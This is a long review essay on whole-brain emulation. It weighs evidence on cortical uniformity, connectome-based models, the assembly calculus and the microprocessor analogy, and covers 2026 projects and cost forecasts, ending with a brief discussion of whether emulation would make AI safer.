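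Training a model on a task can sometimes replace fitting it to recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron and fitted its 734 unknown parameters by training it to detect motion. Its predictions for individual neurons agreed with measurements from 26 studies, which were not used in training. This worked better than the theory might suggest, probably in part because the fly's visual system has a well-understood function and repeats the same circuit across the eye. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the method is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to only a few others, as in real brains.

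The fly results are a real success for neuron-level modelling, because sceptics could reasonably have expected a simulated brain of identical neurons to do nothing useful. But the fly is a favourable case. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and drives much of what the brain does, whereas in the mammalian cortex more of the function comes from learning. Learning can change the strength of synapses without changing their number. After a fly learns to avoid a smell, its synapse counts might be much the same as before, and a model like Shiu's would still respond as if the smell were harmless.

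## Whether the cortex runs a single algorithm

If much of what the mammalian cortex does is learned, finding the procedure that sets its synapses may be more useful than listing each synapse. Some researchers think the same procedure operates in every area. If this hypothesis of cortical uniformity is right, understanding one patch of cortex would explain much of how the rest works.

### From Mountcastle to machine learning

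In a 1978 essay, the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of one processing unit, the cortical column. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", nor anything intrinsically sensory about the sensory areas (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*). On this view, areas do different jobs mainly because they have different inputs and outputs. Mountcastle distinguished his proposal from the psychologist Karl Lashley's older concept of equipotentiality, the idea that one part of the cortex can take over the work of another.

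Mountcastle could not say what the unit computes. Ten years later, in *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex* (1988), he still wrote that nobody could precisely define what any small area of the cortex does. He also listed whether different areas perform different operations as an open question.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the research company Numenta, called Mountcastle's essay the Rosetta Stone of neuroscience and has tried to supply the missing operation. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (2017) proposes that each column learns models of whole objects. For example, a column that receives touch signals from a fingertip would also receive a signal for the finger's location on the object. As the finger moves over a cup, the column could learn what to expect at each location. Columns for several fingers could then together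 identify the object.

*A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (2019) suggests that the location signal comes from cells like grid cells, which track an animal's position. Hawkins and colleagues deduced that columns must have such a signal because columns would need it to predict their input. The theory therefore depends on experimenters finding the signal throughout the cortex.

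The idea of a uniform cortex also appeals to machine-learning researchers, whose systems learn many tasks in the same way, by adjusting connections to reduce errors. Andrew Ng told students of a popular online course that the brain may rely on a single learning algorithm. His evidence included experiments on ferrets whose auditory cortex had learned to process vision.

### Similar tissue, different cells

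Most of the cortex looks much the same under a microscope. It is conventionally divided into six layers, and the basic circuit that Logothetis described recurs in every area examined so far. Mountcastle also relied on a count that found about 110 neurons in each narrow cylinder of tissue throughout the cortex, as Haueis explains in *The life of the cortical column* (2016).

Cortical areas differ in many ways on closer inspection. *Proteomic features of gray matter layers and superficial white matter* (2024) notes that areas with different functions differ in their cells, fibres and connections. In marmosets, *Distribution of calbindin-positive neurons across areas and layers* (2024) found that the density of one class of inhibitory neuron ranged from about 5,000 to 30,000 per cubic millimetre. These cells also made up a larger share of all neurons in some areas than in others, so the areas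 differ in their mix of cells as well as in how densely the cells are packed.

Such differences don't refute uniformity, because different parts can do the same job, as in the model circuits of Prinz and colleagues.

Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams described the cortical column in 2005 as "a structure without a function". *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) reviews their evidence. Cats have columns of neurons that respond to edges at the same angle. Rats and squirrels lack these columns, though they also have neurons that are highly selective for angle. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the usual columns of neurons that prefer one eye. Others had these columns in only part of the visual cortex, yet their vision was intact.

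Columns also lack clear boundaries. About 90% of the synapses made by neurons in a minicolumn connect to cells more than 100 micrometres away. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* concludes that the column has failed as a universal building block, though columns exist in some areas and remain worth studying. The canonical microcircuit, a typical pattern of connections between types of neuron, has no fixed edge and could replace the column in this role. It is not yet known whether all mammals share this pattern.

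This evidence counts against Mountcastle's column more than against a shared algorithm, because a learning rule that acts at every synapse could operate throughout the cortex without any repeated anatomical unit.

### What the rewired ferrets could do

The ferret experiments tested whether an area's input determines its function. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT removed the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus in newborn ferrets. Fibres from the eye grew into this part instead, and it then relayed visual signals to the primary auditory cortex. The researchers did not alter the connections between thalamus and cortex.

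Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) compared this rewired cortex with normal visual cortex in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*. Neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring cells usually respond best to similar angles. In places, patches of cells that respond to different angles meet around a point like the blades of a pinwheel.

| | Visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
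|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to angle | Sharp | Equally sharp | No visual response |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of cells connected to one injected spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of those connections | High | Intermediate | Low |

Visual input had therefore changed both how neurons responded and how they were connected. But the rewired cortex's patches for each angle were larger and less regular than those in ordinary visual cortex, so some of the original tissue's properties seem to have persisted.

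The laboratory then tested whether ferrets could use the rewired pathway. It rewired only one hemisphere and trained the animals to go to one side for a light and to the other for a sound. During training, the lights appeared in the part of the visual field that the normal hemisphere processed. When a light appeared in the part that only the rewired hemisphere processed, the ferrets went to the side they had learned for lights.

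The choice shows that the animals treated the light more like a light than a sound, but it can't show what they experienced. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) goes further and takes it to mean that they experienced the light as visual.

The ferrets still responded to these lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side. They largely stopped responding when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, so that cortex was necessary for the behaviour. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, although they saw less detail than with the normal pathway.

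Makin and Krakauer (2023) point out in *Against cortical reorganisation* that detecting a light doesn't require the new tuning to angles. The stripe test is somewhat more demanding, but it concerned the width of the stripes, not their angle. Nobody had shown that the ferrets used the tuning to angles, the most striking new property of their auditory cortex.

Makin and Krakauer also note that auditory and visual cortex were similar to begin with. Both receive thalamic input in layer 4, amplify it through local excitation and sharpen it through inhibition. The original investigators suggested that primary sensory areas may perform similar operations on any kind of input. This supports uniformity among those areas, but we don't know whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and lacks some of these features.

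### Can cortex take on a new function?

Makin and Krakauer argue more broadly that cortex never acquires a truly new function, even early in life. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it normally lacks, and uses that computation in behaviour. They argue that well-known examples don't meet these criteria because the area could already perform the function to some extent.

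In one example, researchers destroyed the patch of mouse cortex that responds mainly to one whisker. Cells that already responded to that whisker became more responsive, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mice had to rely on it. If neighbouring patches had taken over, more of their cells should have begun responding to the whisker, but this did not happen.

When blind people read Braille, their visual cortex becomes active, and in one experiment magnetic stimulation over it doubled their errors. Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex had taken over touch, because stimulating the area for the reading hand disrupted their reading less. The effects of stimulation also spread to other areas. Later work found most of the unusual activity in higher visual areas, some of which may respond to touch in sighted people too.

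These arguments weaken Lashley's equipotentiality more than Mountcastle's hypothesis. If auditory cortex can process visual signals because it already performs a general operation, that is what we would expect from a uniform cortex. However, Makin and Krakauer also think that genes and connections give each area a distinctive role from early in life. One area might be unable to replace another because the two use different procedures, or because they use the same procedure but the replacement has the wrong connections. Studies of recovery after injury can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

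### Many elementary computations

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) note in *The atoms of neural computation* that after nearly four decades, researchers still had not agreed on whether a single canonical circuit exists. In a companion text, Marcus and colleagues propose that the cortex contains many kinds of building block, each suited to a different basic computation. Sensory areas might have many circuits for recognising patterns, while other areas might specialise in holding information in memory, putting actions in order, or binding variables, which means attaching a particular value to a general placeholder. For example, to apply the rule "give the larger piece to the guest", someone must bind "the guest" to a particular person.

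The companion text also argues that there is little evidence that uniform architectures can account for language and abstract thought. Large language models have since weakened this argument. They consist of many layers of the same design, all trained with one rule, and they handle language and much abstract reasoning. Their success shows that a uniform architecture can be enough for such tasks, but not that the cortex has one.

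The two views may also differ less than they seem to. Layers of the same design in an artificial neural network learn to do different things during training, so a uniform learning procedure could produce the diverse computations that Marcus and colleagues describe. The disagreement would then be about whether development builds different circuits in advance or experience creates them. Comparing cortical areas before and after they receive their normal input would help settle this.

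### Assemblies of neurons

In 2020, the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed the assembly calculus as a specific candidate for the cortex's algorithm. An assembly is a group of neurons in one brain area that fire together and represent something, such as a word or a place.

In the model, each area has $n$ excitatory neurons, and any neuron connects to any other with probability $p$. At each step, neuron $j$ receives the input

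$$I_j(t) = \sum_{i\ \text{active at}\ t} w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the synapse from $i$ to $j$. Only the $k$ neurons with the most input fire at the next step, a simple stand-in for inhibition. If $i$ fires and $j$ fires one step later, the program multiplies $w_{ij}$ by $1+\beta$, so connections that help to activate a neuron become stronger.

The most basic operation is projection, which creates a new assembly in another area. Suppose both areas have a million neurons, $k$ is 1,000, $p$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1. An assembly in the first area fires repeatedly. A neuron in the second area receives 10 synapses from it on average, but the 1,000 that fire first have at least 21. On the next step, these neurons also excite others in their own area, and cells well connected to both groups displace some of the first 1,000. Because synapses onto cells that have fired keep getting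 stronger, fewer cells change at each step and a stable assembly forms.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Projection | An assembly creates a copy of itself in another area |
| Reciprocal projection | The copy can also activate the original |
| Association | Two assemblies in one area share more neurons after firing together |
| Merge | Two assemblies create a third that is linked to both in each direction |
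| Pattern completion | Part of an assembly activates the rest |

Papadimitriou and colleagues used proofs and simulations to show that random networks can carry out these operations. Under further assumptions, they proved that combinations of the operations can perform any computation that fits in the available memory. Members of the group later built a program that uses assemblies to parse English sentences. They specified by hand the brain areas involved and what each word makes those areas do, so the parser shows that assemblies can apply a grammar but doesn't show whether they can learn one.

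Association does resemble an experimental result from people with electrodes in the temporal lobe. Some neurons that had responded to a picture of one person or place began to respond to another after the patient saw the two together. But many models in which synapses strengthen with use would predict this.

Since assemblies can compute almost anything, no ability of the brain could be strong evidence that it uses them. A better test would be to look for the predicted steps, such as a new assembly forming in a second area and its membership changing less and less as the first area keeps firing. The model also has to limit how strong its synapses become. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a synapse strengthened 50 times would become 117 times as strong, so Papadimitriou and colleagues assume that a slower process scales the strengths back down.

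### Tsien's power-of-two rule

The neuroscientist Joe Tsien proposes a rule for how groups of neurons divide up information. If a circuit receives $i$ different inputs, the number of groups is

$$N = 2^i - 1$$

For four kinds of food, this gives 15 groups. Four respond to a single food, six to a pair, four to a set of three, and one to all four. Specific groups could distinguish foods, while general ones could represent food as a category.

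*Brain Computation Is Organized via Power-of-Two-Based Permutation Logic* (Xie, Fox and colleagues, 2016) reports such groups in several brain regions of rodents, for food and for emotional and social information. Dopamine neurons followed a simpler pattern. The groups remained largely intact in mice that lacked NMDA receptors in adulthood. These receptors are important for learning, and Tsien's laboratory takes the result as evidence that the groups form during development. In *Theory of Connectivity*, Li, Liu and Tsien (2016) contrast these pre-programmed groups with the common assumption that wiring is random before learning.

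However, $2^i-1$ is the number of possible combinations of one or more of $i$ inputs, so a population without any special organisation can contain a group for every combination. Suppose that each of 1,000 neurons has a 30% chance of responding to each of four foods, independently of the others. About 103 neurons would respond only to a given food, 44 only to a given pair, 19 only to a given set of three, and 8 to all four. All 15 groups would appear without a pre-programmed rule, and removing NMDA receptors in adulthood need not disturb them.

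The evidence would be stronger if group sizes differed from those expected from independent responses in the way the theory predicts. The rule also can't apply to all of an animal's inputs at once, because 34 inputs would require 17.2 billion groups, more than the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex. The rule might still describe small circuits that each handle a few inputs.

Even then, it would be a rule about which combinations neurons represent. An algorithm would also have to specify how a circuit uses those groups to choose an action or update a memory.

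### A microprocessor as a test case

Better recordings might not be enough to find the algorithm. Jonas and Kording studied this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers. Hobbyists had photographed its circuits, traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that gave the voltage on every wire, so Jonas and Kording had far more complete data than any neuroscientist has for a brain.

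They ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treated each as a behaviour, and then applied standard neuroscience methods.

| Analysis | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect and 1,560 stopped every game | The other 385 stopped only some games, but none is specific to a game |
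| Compare switching with screen brightness | A few transistors strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting it |
| Measure correlations | Weak between pairs, strong across larger groups | Similar to brain data, but uninformative about the procedure |
| Average activity within regions | Rhythms and a spectrum much like the brain's | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
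| Test whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences | It also missed real influences |
| Reduce all activity to six signals | Some matched the clock and the switch between reading and writing | They did not show what the chip does with the data |

Computer engineers can explain the chip much better. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, uses it to move or combine numbers held in small stores called registers, and then fetches the next instruction. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders are part of the unit that does arithmetic. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy.

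One reason is that each game uses many parts of the chip at once. Removing a transistor from an adder may stop Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, even though the adder isn't specific to Donkey Kong. The methods also look for statistical patterns without a hypothesis about what the parts compute. Someone who knows binary arithmetic can look for an adder, but is unlikely to discover one from correlations alone.

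The comparison has limits. A chip has far fewer inputs per component than a brain, and losing one transistor often stops it completely. Jonas and Kording also simulated only the start of each game. They accept that the experiments would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Neuroscientists can sometimes design tasks that come close to making the brain do this, which may be why they understand early vision better than planning.

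The complete wiring diagram was still very useful because it let researchers simulate the chip accurately, but they did not learn from it what procedure the chip follows.

### Three separate claims

People who speak of a single algorithm or equation for the brain often treat three different claims as one. The first is that all areas of the cortex change their synapses by the same learning rule. The second is that they all contain the same circuit. The third is that large-scale activity obeys simple equations, as wave theories and many population models propose. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

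The same learning rule can produce different wiring from different inputs, so areas of cortex with different circuits could still share a rule. In *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* (2025), a network that learned to predict its next input developed connections like those in mouse visual cortex. The same rule applied to sound might produce a different pattern.

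Areas that share a circuit also don't have to share a learning rule. Two areas could start with identical wiring but learn different things from the same experience if one strengthens synapses whenever neurons fire together and the other does so only after a reward. A single circuit can also have several uses, since the same chip ran all three games.

Simple components don't guarantee simple large-scale equations. Deschle and colleagues simulated a network of identical LIF neurons, and two neural mass models failed to match it at most settings. Large-scale equations can also work well even if the underlying circuits differ. Roberts and colleagues obtained similar waves from three kinds of regional model, so one could not infer the circuit from the waves, let alone a learning rule.

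Even a perfect equation for the average can leave the procedure unknown. Consider two networks of 100 neurons arranged in a ring. In network A, each neuron keeps 90% of its activity from one step to the next. In network B, each neuron passes 90% of its activity to its neighbour:

$$\text{A:}\quad x_i(t+1) = 0.9\,x_i(t) + u_i(t)$$

$$\text{B:}\quad x_i(t+1) = 0.9\,x_{i-1}(t) + u_i(t)$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $u_i$ is its outside input. Averaging over all the neurons gives the same equation for both networks:

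$$m(t+1) = 0.9\,m(t) + \bar u(t)$$

where $m$ is the average activity and $\bar u$ the average input. If neuron 5 receives a brief input of 1, the average three steps later is 0.00729 in both. But in network A neuron 5 is still active, so the network remembers where the input arrived. In network B the activity has moved to neuron 8, so the network could measure how much time has passed since a known input.

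A population model would give the average exactly but couldn't distinguish the memory from the timer. A wave model would show the movement in network B, but not whether anything uses it to measure time.

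## What the dispute means for whole-brain emulation

How much detail a brain model needs depends on what it is for. Networks A and B have the same average activity, so a researcher can ignore the difference between them when forecasting that average, but not when copying one of them.

### What each goal requires

| Goal | Coarsest description likely to be enough | What the model can leave out |
|---|---|---|
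| Forecast a resting scan | A few variables per region | Cells, and perhaps all nonlinear behaviour |
| Choose where to operate or stimulate | A population model fitted to the patient | Single neurons, unless the treatment targets particular cells |
| Predict a drug's effect on brain rhythms | A population model that includes receptors | The patient's individual synapses |
| Reproduce the behaviour of a species | Single neurons, typical wiring and realistic learning | Any one animal's memories |
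| Copy one person | That person's own synapses, and anything else that stores what the person has learned | Chance differences from one moment to the next |

The fourth row is the least certain. The fly model, which treated all neurons as identical, predicted feeding well, but wiring varies little between flies, and flies don't learn language as humans do.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade what a model does separately from how its builders made it. They ask how complex its behaviour is, how much of an individual's personality it shows, whether it copes with situations unlike those in its data, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. An emulated fly that walked, fed and courted but never learned to avoid a bad smell would do well on complexity of behaviour but badly on learning.

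### Why averages can't hold a memory

Suppose that one brain region has a neuron that responds to Anna's face and another that responds to Ben's, and a second region has a neuron for each of their names. In someone who knows Anna and Ben, the synapse from each face to the right name has a strength of 1, and the two crossed synapses have a strength of 0. In someone who has mixed them up, these strengths are reversed. A region-level model contains only the total connection strength between the regions, which is 2 in both brains, so the model is identical for both.

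A real model with 400 regions leaves out far more, because each of its 160,000 connection strengths represents about 600 million of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. This argument assumes that memories are stored in the strengths of synapses, as most neuroscientists think. If part of a memory is stored elsewhere in the cell, for example in how easily the neuron fires, a regional average loses that too.

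Training a model on what a person says or writes doesn't solve the problem. A diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an information bottleneck, so the language model trained on a diary would invent childhood memories. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for 50 years would leave about 110 megabytes of text. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 100 trillion synapses would hold 100 terabytes, about 900,000 times as much. Much of the information in the synapses may be redundant, but the text would still lack any event the writer never mentioned.

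Simulating every neuron doesn't preserve a person's memories if a program draws the synapses at random. If a neuron takes its 1,000 inputs from a pool of a million others, two random draws share one input on average. The Digital Brain copies the links between voxels in Jianfeng Feng's brain, but the synapses within them are random, so it couldn't recall his first school. CerebroSim has the same problem because it regenerates its synapses by rule as it runs.

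### Does the brain have software?

Even a complete map of one person's synapses might leave out something important. In *Is the mind a program?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Euan McLean argues that the brain has no clean split between software and hardware. McLean disputes the claim that a practical computer could reproduce a brain's conscious experience by simulating the brain at some coarse level of detail.

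McLean writes that the "software of the brain" would have to be simple enough to run on a computer on Earth, encode every detail of the brain's conscious experience, and be causally closed from lower-level details. Causal closure means that the state of the system at one level is enough to predict what happens next at that level. If spikes were causally closed, for example, we could predict the next spikes from the present ones without knowing about the molecules.

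Engineers design computers so that a program runs the same way whether the chip is warm or cool. Brains evolved without pressure to separate levels in this way, and McLean expects many interdependencies between them. For example, how fast ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, spreads depends on electric fields, ion channels and heat. A model that omits these influences isn't causally closed, because factors outside the model affect what happens in it. But adding them makes the software more complicated, and each of them depends on further details.

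McLean admits that the case for any single mechanism is weak, but argues that there are so many mechanisms that at least one probably matters. This is reasonable, because if each of 20 independent mechanisms had a 10% chance of mattering, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. But on average only two would matter, and a model might be able to include that many. McLean also has to show that the mechanisms that matter take a lot of computation to simulate, as Zac Hatfield-Dodds pointed out in the comments.

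If the argument works, it is worse for population models than for neuron-level ones, because averages leave out the molecules and the individual cells.

### What an abstraction has to capture

Other readers thought causal closure was the wrong test. Charlie Steiner noted that even a laptop fails it, since a loose wire can change what the laptop does and no description of its software includes the wire. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees but thought the brain has less of it than people expect.

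Steven Byrnes replied that a model needs to capture only what the brain does "systematically and robustly", such as speaking in grammatical sentences or pursuing a goal for years. If someone set the heating in his building to 20.1 degrees instead of 20, the tiny change in brain temperature would eventually lead to different thoughts, and perhaps a different decision, but they would still be his thoughts. He compares this to the video game Super Mario 64 running on two chips that round numbers differently. The same long series of button presses will eventually lead to different results on the two chips, but it is obviously the same game.

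Byrnes is right that strict closure is too high a standard. A real brain would not match itself after a temperature change of a tenth of a degree or, if the human-hemisphere model is right, after a single extra spike. But McLean's post is about having the same experience as a particular brain, and this reply mostly shows that "the same" needs a looser definition.

Details that look like noise can matter collectively. For example, a program can estimate π by choosing random points in a square and counting how many land inside a quarter circle. Different random numbers give almost the same answer. But if the program replaces every random number between 0 and 1 with the average, 0.5, all the points land in the same place inside the quarter circle and the estimate is 4. Similarly, an emulation can probably replace the brain's noise with different noise of the same kind, but removing the noise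 could change what the brain does.

It is also hard to know in advance which details have systematic effects. Seth Herd, who worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, argued in the same thread that if consciousness depended on every molecular interaction, a magnetic field or a slight imbalance of salts would knock us out. People do stay conscious in powerful MRI scanners. Yet a small dose of propofol can cause unconsciousness, and the worm's neuropeptides have systematic effects that a wiring diagram doesn't include. McLean's mechanisms are therefore worth testing one by one, but the argument doesn't rule out a practical level of description.

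### Can anyone debug a brain they don't understand?

Byrnes is pessimistic about uploading without reverse engineering for a different reason, which is that errors would be hard to find. Suppose a team scans a brain and runs the model, and it goes into a seizure after two seconds. The cause might be a misread synapse, a missing neuropeptide, or a slightly wrong threshold in one type of cell. An engineer who knows what a part is for can check whether it does its job, but a team without that knowledge wouldn't know where to look.

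The fly model provides some support for this. Shiu and colleagues could suggest why the model failed on the neuron type Phantom because they knew what those neurons do in real flies. If the failure had been in a part of the brain whose function nobody knew, they might not have noticed it.

Supporters of the bottom-up approach could reply that researchers can debug a copy by comparing it with the original, part by part. If a model neuron fires 20 times a second and the real one fires five times on the same input, the model is wrong, and researchers can tell this without knowing what the neuron is for. Isbister and colleagues worked this way when they set each synapse to match recordings from pairs of cells. Similarly, the simulator of the MOS 6502 chip runs games correctly even if its users don't understand the chip.

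This is a good answer for small animals, where researchers can record and stimulate most of the neurons. They can't make the comparison in a human brain. Scanning at the level of synapses also destroys the tissue, so an emulation of a particular person can't be tested against the original brain.

Byrnes thinks that people can work out what each useful part of the brain does and write ordinary code that does the same thing. Byrnes expects an emulation built this way to fit on fewer than 100 GPUs, whereas Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons would need about 20,000. The danger of Byrnes's approach is that the emulation will lack whatever its designers overlooked, and if they base their tests on the same understanding of the brain, they won't notice what is missing.

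### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The largest new project of 2026 uses neither route. On 2 November, Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a plan to train an artificial neural network on recordings of human brain activity. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team hopes to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford would not disclose the amount.

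The recordings will come from 7-tesla fMRI, which can locate brain activity precisely, and a wearable MEG helmet, which can time it precisely. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten research campaigns, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants in mid-November.

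The team proposes that a model forced to match fMRI, MEG and behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than any of the recordings, rivalling electrodes inside the skull. They call this super-resolution. Combining fMRI and MEG should reveal more than either does alone, but the team will record them at different times, so no moment of spontaneous activity will appear in both.

The data also can't determine a person's synapses. Each participant will provide about 140 hours of data. If all of it were fMRI, with one measurement per cubic millimetre per second, that would be about 500 billion measurements, or one for every 200 synapses. Neighbouring measurements resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent measurements would. A model trained on other brains could fill in what is typical, but not one person's memories. By Zanichelli and colleagues'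 definition, the result would be a simulation.

The human project's model could still be useful. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes an earlier Stanford model that predicts how neurons in mouse visual cortex respond to images. The human project can't yet match that level of detail because its scanners don't record single neurons. But the team has a sound plan for checking its model, which is to test it on conditions it hasn't seen, on other groups' data and against simpler models. This is a stricter test than comparing the Digital Brain with the same scan that was used to set its synapses.

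The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility. Its article *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Neuralink and other groups have also released or begun building large models trained on brain data this year, and that neuroscientists disagree about whether good predictions will explain how the brain works. Bing Wen Brunton, whose group made the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault debated that question in The Journal of Neuroscience in November, as well as whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

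Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, told Chan that the model should help work out where to disturb a diseased brain to make it healthy. But recordings of people watching scenes, which show how the brain responds to sights and sounds, may not show how it responds to a magnetic pulse or an implanted electrode. The team would probably also need recordings of brains during such interventions.

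### Starting with small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy instead. Researchers would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worm, larval zebrafish or fly, including recordings of what happens when they stimulate particular cells. They could then add features such as neuropeptides or glia to a model one at a time and see whether its predictions improve. This would replace workshop participants' guesses with measurements. The same data could also settle part of the dispute over averaging, because researchers could merge more and more neurons in a working fish model until it stopped predicting the fish's behaviour.

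The most advanced example is a zebrafish project by Harvard, Janelia and Google. According to Schons, the team recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval fish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the wiring diagram in 2026. Worms have fewer neurons but are hard to record because their heads swing and bodies twist as they crawl. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons in a worm that can't move and less than a third in one that can.

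For mice and humans, the plan is to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, using rules learned in small animals. If this works, it will also be the best answer to Byrnes, because researchers will have tested the rules on brains they can fully observe. Schons calls the approach speculative and underexplored. A rule that holds in a fish may not hold in the human cortex, which has cell types that fish lack.

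### Current forecasts

| Forecast | Fly or larval zebrafish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Three to eight years; about $100 million | 2030s; about $1 billion | Late 2040s; tens of billions of dollars |
| Allen Institute | Three to eight years | Not given | Probably a few decades |
| Anders Sandberg, 2014 | Not given | Not given | 50% chance before 2059, if ever |

The forecasts from Schons and the Allen Institute are not independent, because Schons led the 2025 report, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute co-wrote it, and the institute's article is about it. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also predicts emulations of animals with under a million neurons within the decade, but puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

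Schons gives very wide margins of error. The mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human one could take another 20 to 50 years, pushing it to the end of the century. Both dates also depend on first succeeding with a small animal. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. These are therefore forecasts for a typical human brain, and nobody in the table gives a date for copying a particular person.

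The cost of mapping has fallen faster than many people expected. The 2023 Wellcome report put the cost of a mouse connectome in the billions. Schons now thinks one is possible in about five years for $100 million, though another estimate in the same essay is in the low hundreds of millions. One reason for the fall is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses. Another is a method that gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, which makes its branches easier to follow.

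Schons extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. The table's estimate for a whole emulation is lower, at tens of billions, which makes sense only if equipment becomes much cheaper.

Sandberg's forecast instead comes from a model that drew thousands of random scenarios for how much detail an emulation needs and how fast computers improve, with a computing budget of between a million and a billion dollars. *Computing cost floor soon* quotes the result as a 25% chance that emulation arrives before 2047 and a 75% chance before 2074, provided that it ever arrives. It objects to Sandberg's assumption that the cost of computing would soon stop falling. A bigger problem today is that researchers lack data about neurons, and faster computers don't supply it.

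### Emulation and artificial intelligence

Some researchers hope emulation will make AI safer, because a system with a human architecture might share human values. Schons started with this motive but is now less sure of it, given how fast AI is developing. Today's AI systems became highly capable without copying a brain, and even the optimistic date for a human emulation is more than 20 years away.

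*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work, that they aren't obviously more trustworthy, and that one could learn about human values with fewer resources from people and language models. The point about trust is fair for generic emulations, since nobody would know whose values they had. A faithful copy of a person with a good record might be more trustworthy, but that is the hardest kind of emulation to make.

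The Allen Institute suggests a more modest benefit: engineers could learn from brains how to build AI that needs less data and energy. This might not require emulating a human brain, because a fly's brain is also very efficient.

For now, AI is helping emulation more than the reverse. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process as much, because someone still has to preserve, stain and image the tissue, and chemistry limits how fast those steps can go.
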